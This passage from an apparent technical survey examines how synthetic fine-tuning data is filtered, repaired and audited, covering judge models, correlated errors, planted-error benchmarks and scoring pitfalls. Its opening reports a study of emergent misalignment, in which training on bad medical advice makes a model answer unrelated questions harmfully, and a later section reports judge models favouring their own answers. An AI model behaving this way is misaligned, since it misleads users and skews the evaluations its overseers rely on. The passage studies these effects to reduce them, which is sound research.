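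Correcting a bad item may help much more than deleting it, if a reliable correction is available. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data contained 6,849 items of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. Epifano either deleted a fixed share of the bad items or had another model write correct answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

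| Bad items changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting 25% of the bad items also raised the quality of answers to new medical questions by 17.3 points out of 100, compared with 4.5 for deleting them. Part of the advantage comes from having more good medical answers in the data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad items and added correct answers to the same number of new questions, the rate was 23.1%, about midway between the rates for deletion and correction. Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping their advice had no clear benefit.

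These items were harmful throughout, and about half of them stayed in the data unchanged even in the 50% condition. Deletion would leave far less bad material in a dataset with a few wrong dates, so correction might have a smaller advantage there. Epifano also mentions work by Masud and Parvez that leaves the text unchanged but excludes the most influential tokens from training. That approach could suit an answer with one wrong number, if a filter can locate it.

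### Repair compared with plain retry

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* compares discarding, retrying and repairing on the same material. The study started from 1,500 passages, 500 each from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote about 8,000 question-answer pairs, and the pipeline stored the exact source passage with every pair. About 20% of the pairs contained one of four planted faults: a contradiction of the passage, reliance on the model's memory instead of the passage, a mismatch with the passage's field, or a poor question.

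Each pair had to pass two checks by a judge model. The support check compared the answer's claims with the stored passage and required a score of 0.8. The quality check, in which the judge did not see the passage, rated traits such as helpfulness and required a score of 0.7.

The team first tested the checks on 3,507 examples from FaithDial, a set of dialogues with labels for faithfulness. As in the test of ScIRGen's filter, precision and recall refer to keeping faithful answers. These are the results with the largest judge, which has 35 billion parameters:

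| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, exact passage | 0.588 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| Support, retrieved passage | 0.566 | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| Quality score alone | 0.272 | 0.140 | 0.184 |
| Checklist (CheckEval), exact passage | 0.695 | 0.651 | 0.672 |

The quality score is no substitute for a support check, since it rejected 86% of the faithful answers. The evidence for storing the exact passage is weaker, because doing so raised F1 by only 0.024, and retrieval did slightly better with the 14-billion-parameter judge (0.514 against 0.494). Using a checklist made more difference than storing the passage. Storing the passage also cut the checklist's run time with the smaller judge from 360 to 162 seconds.

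Even with the exact passage, 41% of the answers that passed the team's own support check were unfaithful. FaithDial is a hard test for precision because at most 30% of the answers tested were faithful. That limit follows from the results of one judge prompt, which passed 98% of the faithful answers with a precision of 29%. The same check would have higher precision on a cleaner dataset.

On the 8B generator's data, the 35B judge rejected 8.5% of pairs for support alone, 36.6% for quality alone and 17.8% for both. Only 28% of the rejected pairs failed both checks, and the study's conclusion is that a pipeline needs both. The checks seem to measure different things, but the small overlap doesn't show that the quality check's rejections were right. The quality check's strictness also depends heavily on the judge. With the same data and thresholds, 58% of pairs passed both checks under the 14B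 judge and 37% under the 35B judge.

Poor questions were the hardest fault to catch. With the 14B judge, the checks caught 42% of the poor questions planted in the 8B generator's data and 89% of the contradictions. With the 1.7B generator, they caught only 17% to 27% of each kind of fault, perhaps because such a small model often failed to write the error it was told to.

A support score below 0.5 suggests that the generator didn't use the passage, so the repair pipeline first tries a prompt that allows only material from the passage. If the score is higher, the pipeline treats the failure as chance and first regenerates the answer at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 (higher temperatures make the output more random). If the first remedy fails, it tries the other, and it can also write a new question. An answer that fails the quality check gets one rewrite aimed at its lowest-scoring quality.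 Plain retry reruns the original prompt up to five times. The repair's regeneration at 0.7 is also a plain retry, because the original attempt used that temperature.

For the 8B generator and the 14B judge, discarding kept 4,649 of 8,039 pairs (58%), retrying kept 72%, and repair kept 7,114 (88.5%). Repair needed up to six model calls in sequence for a single item. All the data curation in the study took only about 18 hours on one A100 processor, but the sequential calls could become a bottleneck with millions of items.

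The study also reports that repair caught 89.3% of the planted errors and retry only 48.7%, but these two figures do not appear to measure the same thing. Only 11.5% of all pairs were still rejected after repair. Even if all of them had planted errors, they would account for just 57% of the planted errors. The 89.3% must therefore include pairs that failed at first but were accepted after repair.

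The study's other figures support this reading. Repair's reported rejection rates are 89.3% for the fifth of pairs with planted errors and 29.3% for the rest. Together these make 41% of all pairs, close to the 42% that failed the first time. The same calculation for retry gives 27%, close to the 28% still rejected at the end. A retry that replaced a planted error with a sound answer would lower retry's rejection rate, even though the error was gone.

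By this arithmetic, at least 500 pairs that had failed with planted errors re-entered the dataset after repair. Repair clearly gave a higher yield, but the study doesn't report how many errors remained in the final data under either method, so it is still unknown whether repair also gives cleaner data.

The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 new instructions, scoring its answers by their ROUGE-L similarity to reference answers.

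| Generator | Unfiltered | Both checks, failures discarded | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4B | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| 8B | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Without any filter, moving from the smallest generator to the largest raised the score by about 0.05. Filtering with both checks added 0.016 for the smallest generator and 0.003 for the others. With the largest generator, repair gave a lower score than no filtering.

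The team warns that these small differences may be noise. Most versions had only about 3,000 training items, every model came from the Qwen3 family, and the passages covered three fields. The measures are also poorly suited to finding false claims. ROUGE-L counts shared words, and the study's faithfulness score measures how similar an answer is to its passage, so one wrong number barely changes either. The results show that filtering had little effect on how closely answers resembled good ones overall, but they are weak evidence about its effect on factual errors.

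In mathematics, later training may make some repairs unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy after fine-tuning barely correlated with its accuracy after reinforcement learning on school-level problems. It suggests that checking final answers during reinforcement learning may matter more than removing every faulty step beforehand. This approach needs answers that a program can check, which most factual instructions lack.

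CuratorKIT, the toolkit that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built around this method, sorts failures into nine types and tries to repair six of them. It infers the cause of a failure from the remedy that works. For example, if the strict prompt produces an answer that passes, it records that the generator had relied on memory. A single diagnosis is weak evidence because one success could be luck, but the totals may show a developer that the main prompt needs changing. CuratorKIT also saves every rejected item with the reason for its rejection, so someone can later check whether the filter removed good answers about rare subjects.

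### Filters that model developers disclose

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a 30-billion-parameter model, describes fine-tuning on more than 18 million examples. The pipeline checks all of them and discards any with a broken structure, repetitive reasoning, or phrases such as "our nation" that suggest a nationalistic viewpoint. Judge models check simulated tool use for actions that don't fit the task. They also check science items for format, intent and consistent reasoning. A classifier screens the safety data.

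The filters for GPU programs and formal proofs are stricter. GPU programs must compile and match the results of reference code. For formal mathematics, the pipeline made up to four attempts at each proof, with eight rounds of correction, and a compiler verified the results. Retrying is much safer here than with a judge model, because repeated attempts don't make a false proof more likely to pass. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original theorem.

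In describing the fine-tuning data, NVIDIA lists no factual check for the general chat answers, which other models wrote in response to real users' prompts. It retrieved passages from scientific articles to write some of the science questions, but lists no check of the answers against those passages. NVIDIA may have run checks it didn't describe. It says that filtering ensures "verifiable samples", but readers can't tell from the report how many false claims the data contain.

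*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using GPT-4.1 to regenerate answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for older instruction data, whether or not those answers had failed a check. This probably removes many of the older models' errors, but GPT-4.1 can introduce others, and its answers may contain more facts that the trained model doesn't know.

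Earlier training stages may not filter out false content either. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* says that its method has no human step to remove non-factual text and that later training must also address factual accuracy. If the instruction data aren't checked for accuracy, errors from both stages can reach the finished model.

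## How well the filters can be measured

A developer who adds a filter to a pipeline needs to know how many bad items still get through, how many good ones the filter discards, and whether filtering improves the trained model. Precision (the share of kept items that are faithful) measures the first, and recall (the share of faithful items that the filter keeps) measures the second.

Suppose that a share $s$ of the items is faithful before filtering, that faithful items pass at the rate $r_F$ (the recall), and that unfaithful ones pass at the rate $r_U$. Then

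$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r_F}{s\,r_F + (1-s)\,r_U}, \qquad \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{r_F}{r_U}$$

The second equation expresses the same relationship in odds, so two audits, one before filtering and one after, are enough to calculate the ratio $r_F/r_U$.

In Genie, for example, Yehudai and colleagues found that 53% of answers were faithful before filtering and 76% after. The odds of an answer being faithful rose from 53/47, or 1.13, to 76/24, or 3.17, so faithful answers passed the filter about 2.8 times as often as unfaithful ones. Because each audit covered only 100 answers, the true share could be from 43% to 63% before filtering and from 67% to 83% after, and the ratio could be from 1.5 to 5.1.

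The ratio of the pass rates for good and bad data doesn't determine the recall. Genie's figures fit a filter that passes 90% of the good data and 32% of the bad, but they also fit one that passes 28% and 10%, which would throw away most of the good data. The yield would distinguish the two cases.

Now take 100,000 items and a filter that passes 70% of faithful items and 25% of unfaithful ones, which is also a ratio of 2.8. Its value depends heavily on how bad the data were to begin with:

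| | 47% unfaithful at the start | 5% unfaithful at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful items kept | 37,100 | 66,500 |
| Faithful items discarded | 15,900 | 28,500 |
| Unfaithful items kept | 11,750 | 1,250 |
| Unfaithful items discarded | 35,250 | 3,750 |
| Unfaithful share of what remains | 24% | 1.8% |
| Good items lost per bad item removed | 0.45 | 7.6 |

With the cleaner data, the filter's precision is 98%, but 88% of the examples it discards are fine. A developer with a good generator may reasonably decide that filtering isn't worth it. The right-hand column probably also overstates the filter's performance, since it assumes that the filter catches the same proportion of errors in both datasets, and a better generator's remaining errors tend to be subtler.

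### Human audits

Having people read a sample is the most direct way to measure a filter, but it takes more reading than most projects do. With the cleaner data above, 100 items sampled before filtering would include about five unfaithful ones, and 100 sampled after filtering would include about two. Chance could easily produce that difference. A developer would need roughly 520 items in each sample to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

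Auditing the discarded items takes less work. In the same example, a reader who checked 100 discarded items would find about 88 sound ones, enough to show that the filter is wasteful. Samples of kept and discarded items, together with the yield, give both precision and recall. An audit of the kept items alone can't show how many sound items the filter discarded.

A larger sample doesn't help if the readers disagree. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 claims, each with a document, from 14 public benchmarks. They had four language models check every claim and picked out 344 cases in which a model had contradicted the benchmark's label and given reasoning that looked sound. Two of the researchers then examined these cases, spending about four minutes on each. In the first round they agreed only 52.4% of the time. This selection favored hard cases, so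 agreement on ordinary items should be higher.

Much of the disagreement was over claims that careful readers could judge differently. In one case, a news article mentions "United" and the claim mentions the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, so only a reader who knows the nickname would call the claim supported. Other cases were about rounding, such as whether a document that says 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

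People agree even less about which words are wrong, and this matters for filters that trim answers. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, took 154 model outputs that several annotators had each marked up and compared each annotator's markings with the majority view of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.65 when measured by overlapping characters but only 0.29 when measured by exactly matching passages. A detector that can't reproduce the exact boundaries may therefore do no worse than a person.

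Readers' mistakes also make a filter look weaker than it is. Suppose readers catch 90% of unfaithful items but also wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones. In the cleaner dataset, they would label 9.3% of items unfaithful before filtering and 6.6% after. The audit would show a 29% cut in the unfaithful share, although the true cut is 63%.

### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid much of this reading by planting errors in sound items. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) builds a benchmark this way, on the grounds that natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, differ from model to model, and are expensive to annotate. The researchers then know which items are bad and exactly where the fault lies, so they can measure recall just by counting how many of the bad items a filter catches.

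The count may not apply to natural errors, because planted ones are usually simpler. According to *CECoR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most methods of planting errors corrupt a single name or short phrase, whereas real mistakes often involve several parts of a claim, such as two names that no longer fit together or a rewording that changes the order of events. Their method splits a claim into reasoning steps and corrupts one, which gives more varied errors. But they keep a corrupted claim only if a check confirms that it contradicts the evidence, which ensures that the errors are real but also removes any that are too subtle for the check. For one of their two main benchmarks, which has no corrected versions of its false claims, they made the test set by planting errors with the same method they used for the training data.

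Detectors that catch crude errors can fail on subtle ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the overall meaning of an answer with that of its source. When the "hallucinations" were answers swapped in from other questions, the detectors raised no false alarms. On HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers by ChatGPT, they flagged every faithful answer as well, which makes them useless there. In that set, 87% of the false answers were slight rewordings or plausible inferences from the source. *The Semantic Illusion* presents HaluEval's errors as real ones, but Belikova and Rykov class the benchmark as synthetic because its creators generated the false answers deliberately and filtered them. The comparison therefore shows how much difficulty varies among artificial errors, but not how the detectors would do on natural ones.

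DONKII also found that a score based on token probabilities did far better on planted errors than on the natural errors already in Alpaca.

Training on planted errors can nevertheless work. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for false statements in reviews of scientific papers, trained only on planted errors. Annotators searched 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and found genuine errors in 20. The detector caught all 20. With so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 83%, which is still good. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 252 of them. That may be acceptable for a person deciding which reviews to reread, but an automatic filter would discard more than 12 sound reviews for every one with an error.

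A recall figure also depends on the mix of faults the researchers planted. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, the filters caught 89% of planted contradictions but only 42% of poor questions. Recall would be 74% if the four types of fault were equally common, but 55% if poor questions made up 70% of the faults and the other types 10% each. A larger judge didn't help with poor questions, catching only 28% of them.

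### Judges that make the same mistakes

Judge models are the cheapest way to audit a filter, and many pipelines already use one as the filter. However, a judge may make the same factual errors as the generator and so fail to detect them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

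$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a generator and a judge each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%, so the judge misses one-fifth of the generator's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and the judge misses nearly half of them.

The usual remedy is a judge from a different model family. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when they used a probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. In the example, that reduces the jointly accepted share from 9.8% to 8.2%, and the judge still misses 41% of the generator's errors. The measured drop was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe the share rose slightly. The judge's accuracy therefore matters more than whether it is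 related to the generator. Both models judged the same fixed claims in these experiments, and their errors may be more closely correlated when one judges text that the other has written.

A better judge can also share more of its mistakes with the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. If a generator and judge each accepted 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.5, both would accept 5.5%. That is fewer errors overall, but the judge would miss 55% of the generator's errors.

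Adding judges helps less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth if the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Its nine judges had a $\bar\phi$ of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of such judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Seo and colleagues found wrong labels in other benchmarks, so some of the 51 items may be mislabeled, but probably not most.

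A different type of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on grading by rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the decision models. Possible reasons include that the models had similar training and that the human graders followed conventions the rubric left out.

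Judges can also favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, but the size of the bias depends on the measure. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers about 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Terra apparently gives low scores in general, but is less strict with its own answers. It might therefore reject many of its own answers if used with a fixed threshold, but would mostly choose its own in a pipeline that generates several candidates and keeps the best.

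Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without human labels. They give both models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about the false one. Suppose that in 100 pairs the two models jointly accept ten false statements, and that in six of these pairs they also both accept the true one. The check would detect those six shared errors and miss the other four.

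The test cannot detect the other four, because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is still consistent. In the worst case measured, 37% of the claims that two models' written answers both accepted were false, but the test could guarantee only that at least 11% were. A low result is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare, though a high result is good evidence of a problem.

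### Benchmarks for detectors

A developer who can't afford an audit will probably choose a checker by its published score. FaithLens, the checker that writes an explanation with each verdict, has a strong one. On 12 sets of claims and documents, *FaithLens* reports an average macro-F1 of 86.4 for its 8-billion-parameter model, 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The 0.3-point difference between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

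A score of 86 on a balanced benchmark means less in a dataset with few errors. If a checker catches 86% of unfaithful items and passes 86% of faithful ones, it would remove 4,300 of the 5,000 bad items in the cleaner dataset, leaving it under 1% unfaithful. It would also discard 13,300 good items, about three for every bad one removed. That is still a substantial loss, though much better than with the Genie-like filter above.

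The benchmarks also contain errors. Seo and colleagues examined their 344 doubtful cases and found that the models were wrong in 68, the benchmark's label was wrong in 117, and 159 were ambiguous. In the whole collection, 6.7% of labels were therefore wrong and 9.1% of items had no clear answer. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second of nine models, ahead of OpenAI's o1, to fifth.

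The corrected labels are better, but the correction procedure may bias the results. Seo and colleagues looked for errors only where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label, so any annotator mistake that all four models shared remains. The corrections could also favour checkers that reason like those four models, and a specialised checker such as MiniCheck is less likely to reason like them. Leaving the four models out of the ranking removes the most obvious bias, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that other large models may make similar judgements.

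The collection is also easier in one respect than real instruction data, which often contains claims that are unverifiable or ambiguous on their own. A language model had already removed such claims, about 42% of the original set. One example is "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to.

*FaithLens* used the corrected benchmarks, so the known label errors don't affect its results, but its training data were also filtered. The team started with 52,000 examples, many of them synthetic, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 give a verdict and an explanation for each. They discarded an example if the verdict differed from the existing label, if the explanation didn't make the correct label more probable, or if the example didn't help with a varied set of other cases, which left about 28,000. The first rule removes hard examples that DeepSeek got wrong and doesn't catch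 wrong labels that DeepSeek agreed with.

The model trained without filtering scored 81.2, five points lower than the one trained with it, so the filtering clearly worked. This is one of the cleaner demonstrations that filtering generated data can improve a trained model, because the test labels came from separate benchmarks. However, the model was trained for a narrow task with yes-or-no answers, which is very different from the range of tasks in general instruction data.

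Some detectors have no human labels in their main test either. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a detector trained to mark the wrong words in mathematical solutions. Four models supplied the training labels, and the test used the average of GPT-5's and o3's markings as the correct answer. Even GPT-5 scored only about 87 out of 100 against this average on one set of problems, and o3 about 82, so the two evidently disagreed quite often. Human raters gave the markings 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics, which is reassuring. But the test mostly measures how closely TokenHD matches GPT-5 and o3, and it can't reveal an error that both missed.

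Scores from different benchmarks are seldom comparable. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, the same prediction by the same detector scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, name or sentence. An average score can also hide the kinds of error a detector misses. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "flickering" errors, which change each time a model answers, from "ghost" errors, which the model repeats, and finds persistent differences in how well detectors catch the two. A filter based on agreement between answers lets ghost errors through, and a developer can't tell how many from the overall score alone.

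### Scoring the trained model

A developer could set these difficulties aside and check only whether the trained model has improved, but the result would still depend on the grading method.

If a checker filters a dataset and then grades what remains, it passes every item, because it kept only the items it had already passed. In the first column of the table above, it would report no unfaithful items, although there are 11,750. If the same checker grades a model trained on that data, the model's score is also inflated, though by less, because the model has learned to write in ways the checker accepts.

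Genie uses the same reward model to filter training examples and to evaluate the trained model, as it does with its entailment model. On ASQA questions, the model trained on data from crawled pages scored 85.1 on this reward model, while the human reference answers scored 72.1. The model's answers may have been better, but training on examples that the reward model scores highly would also give this result.

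Using the same checker to filter data and grade the results doesn't always invalidate a comparison. In Newman and colleagues' experiment, MiniCheck was the external filter and also graded the final biographies. That should have favored the external filter, but the internal filter did better, which makes the result more believable.

Some studies measure "faithfulness" by how closely an answer resembles its source. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* does this with BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context. Across 15 combinations of generator and filter, the scores ranged only from 0.853 to 0.868.

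A simpler measure, the share of an answer's words that appear in the source, can score a false answer above a faithful one. With the Kilimanjaro passage as the source, "Kilimanjaro rises 5,985 metres above sea level" is false because two digits are swapped, but it scores 86% because six of its seven words are in the passage. "The mountain's summit is nearly six kilometres high" is a fair paraphrase but scores 13%. BERTScore would give the paraphrase a higher score, but the swapped digits would barely lower the false sentence's score. Zhu and colleagues point out a related fault in tests of error correction, where measures based on wording can reward a model for leaving a false claim almost unchanged.

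A refusal contains no false claims, so a careless scoring rule may count it as perfectly accurate. Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model refused 252 of 500 requests for a biography, while the model trained on the original answers refused four, so the way refusals are scored can strongly affect a comparison of the two. The figures below assume, for simplicity, that every biography a model wrote had that model's average share of supported claims.

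| Treatment of refusals | Original answers | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Count as fully correct | 37% | 78% |
| Leave out | 36% | 56% |
| Count as fully wrong | 36% | 28% |

The same answers can therefore show that the filter more than doubled accuracy or that it did harm, depending on which of the three treatments is used. None of them is right for every purpose. Reporting supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals separately, as Becker and colleagues do, lets readers choose the treatment that suits theirs.

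Even with good grading, a model trained on filtered data needs to be compared with one trained on the unfiltered data and another trained on a random selection the same size as the filtered set. Otherwise, a gain could come from having less data or from shorter answers. Shorter answers accounted for about half of the gain in Newman and colleagues' experiment.

### Should a filter remove what is false or what is useless?

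All of these measures are based on the assumption that a good filter removes false or unfaithful items. Some researchers instead judge a filter only by the model trained on the data it keeps. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Let Training Guide Selection* with FROST, a filter that never checks whether an item is correct.

FROST runs during training, on a mixture of real and synthetic data. For each synthetic item $i$ it computes

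$$u_i = \hat{R} \cdot g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for the item, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights, and $\hat{R}$ is a running average of the gradients for recent real data. If $u_i$ is positive, a small training step on the synthetic item should also improve the model's performance on real data. FROST keeps a whole batch of synthetic items if its average score is moderate compared with recent batches. Otherwise, it drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the items and any with extremely high scores. One reason to drop extremely high scores is that, in a test with images, high-scoring batches gave faster improvement at first but lower accuracy after 30 steps.

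The team tested FROST on a model that turns questions into database queries, using 8,659 human-written examples and 34,636 synthetic ones:

| Training data | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Human-written only | 57.1% |
| With all synthetic data | 64.8% |
| With a random 20.4% of synthetic data removed | 64.1% |
| With 20.4% removed by FROST | 65.7% |

The gain over using all the data is about nine questions in a test of roughly a thousand, so it could be luck. The result from Meta's advertising system is more persuasive. The synthetic examples in that test linked purchases to adverts by guesswork, and nobody could check the links. Adding all of these examples made the model's predictions 0.211% worse than training on real data alone, while adding only those that FROST kept made the predictions 0.096% better. Removing 70% of the synthetic examples at random instead still left the predictions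 slightly worse than with real data alone.

Developers filter data to get a better model, and the data's correctness is an imperfect guide to whether the model will improve. Training on Self-Instruct data helped GPT-3 although nearly half of the items had a fault. The *OpenThoughts* project found no consistent benefit from verifying answers. Training a model on true claims that are new to it can even make it less accurate, and a filter that checks only for truth can't detect that problem.

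But an item's usefulness always depends on the test or reference data used to measure it. FROST's experiments covered images, database queries and adverts, and none of them measured whether a model states false facts. An item that wrongly puts Kilimanjaro in Kenya would probably get a good score, because it mostly teaches a model to give a short, direct answer, as real data also do. The error would barely affect the score unless the real data included Kilimanjaro's location. The method also needs real examples that developers trust, and people often generate instruction data because they have too few of those.

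Judging a filter by usefulness makes sense for database queries, because the test runs each query and a bad one gives the wrong result. With factual data, a filter can leave a falsehood in the data without lowering the test score, because no benchmark has a question about every town, drug and scholarship that a large instruction dataset mentions.
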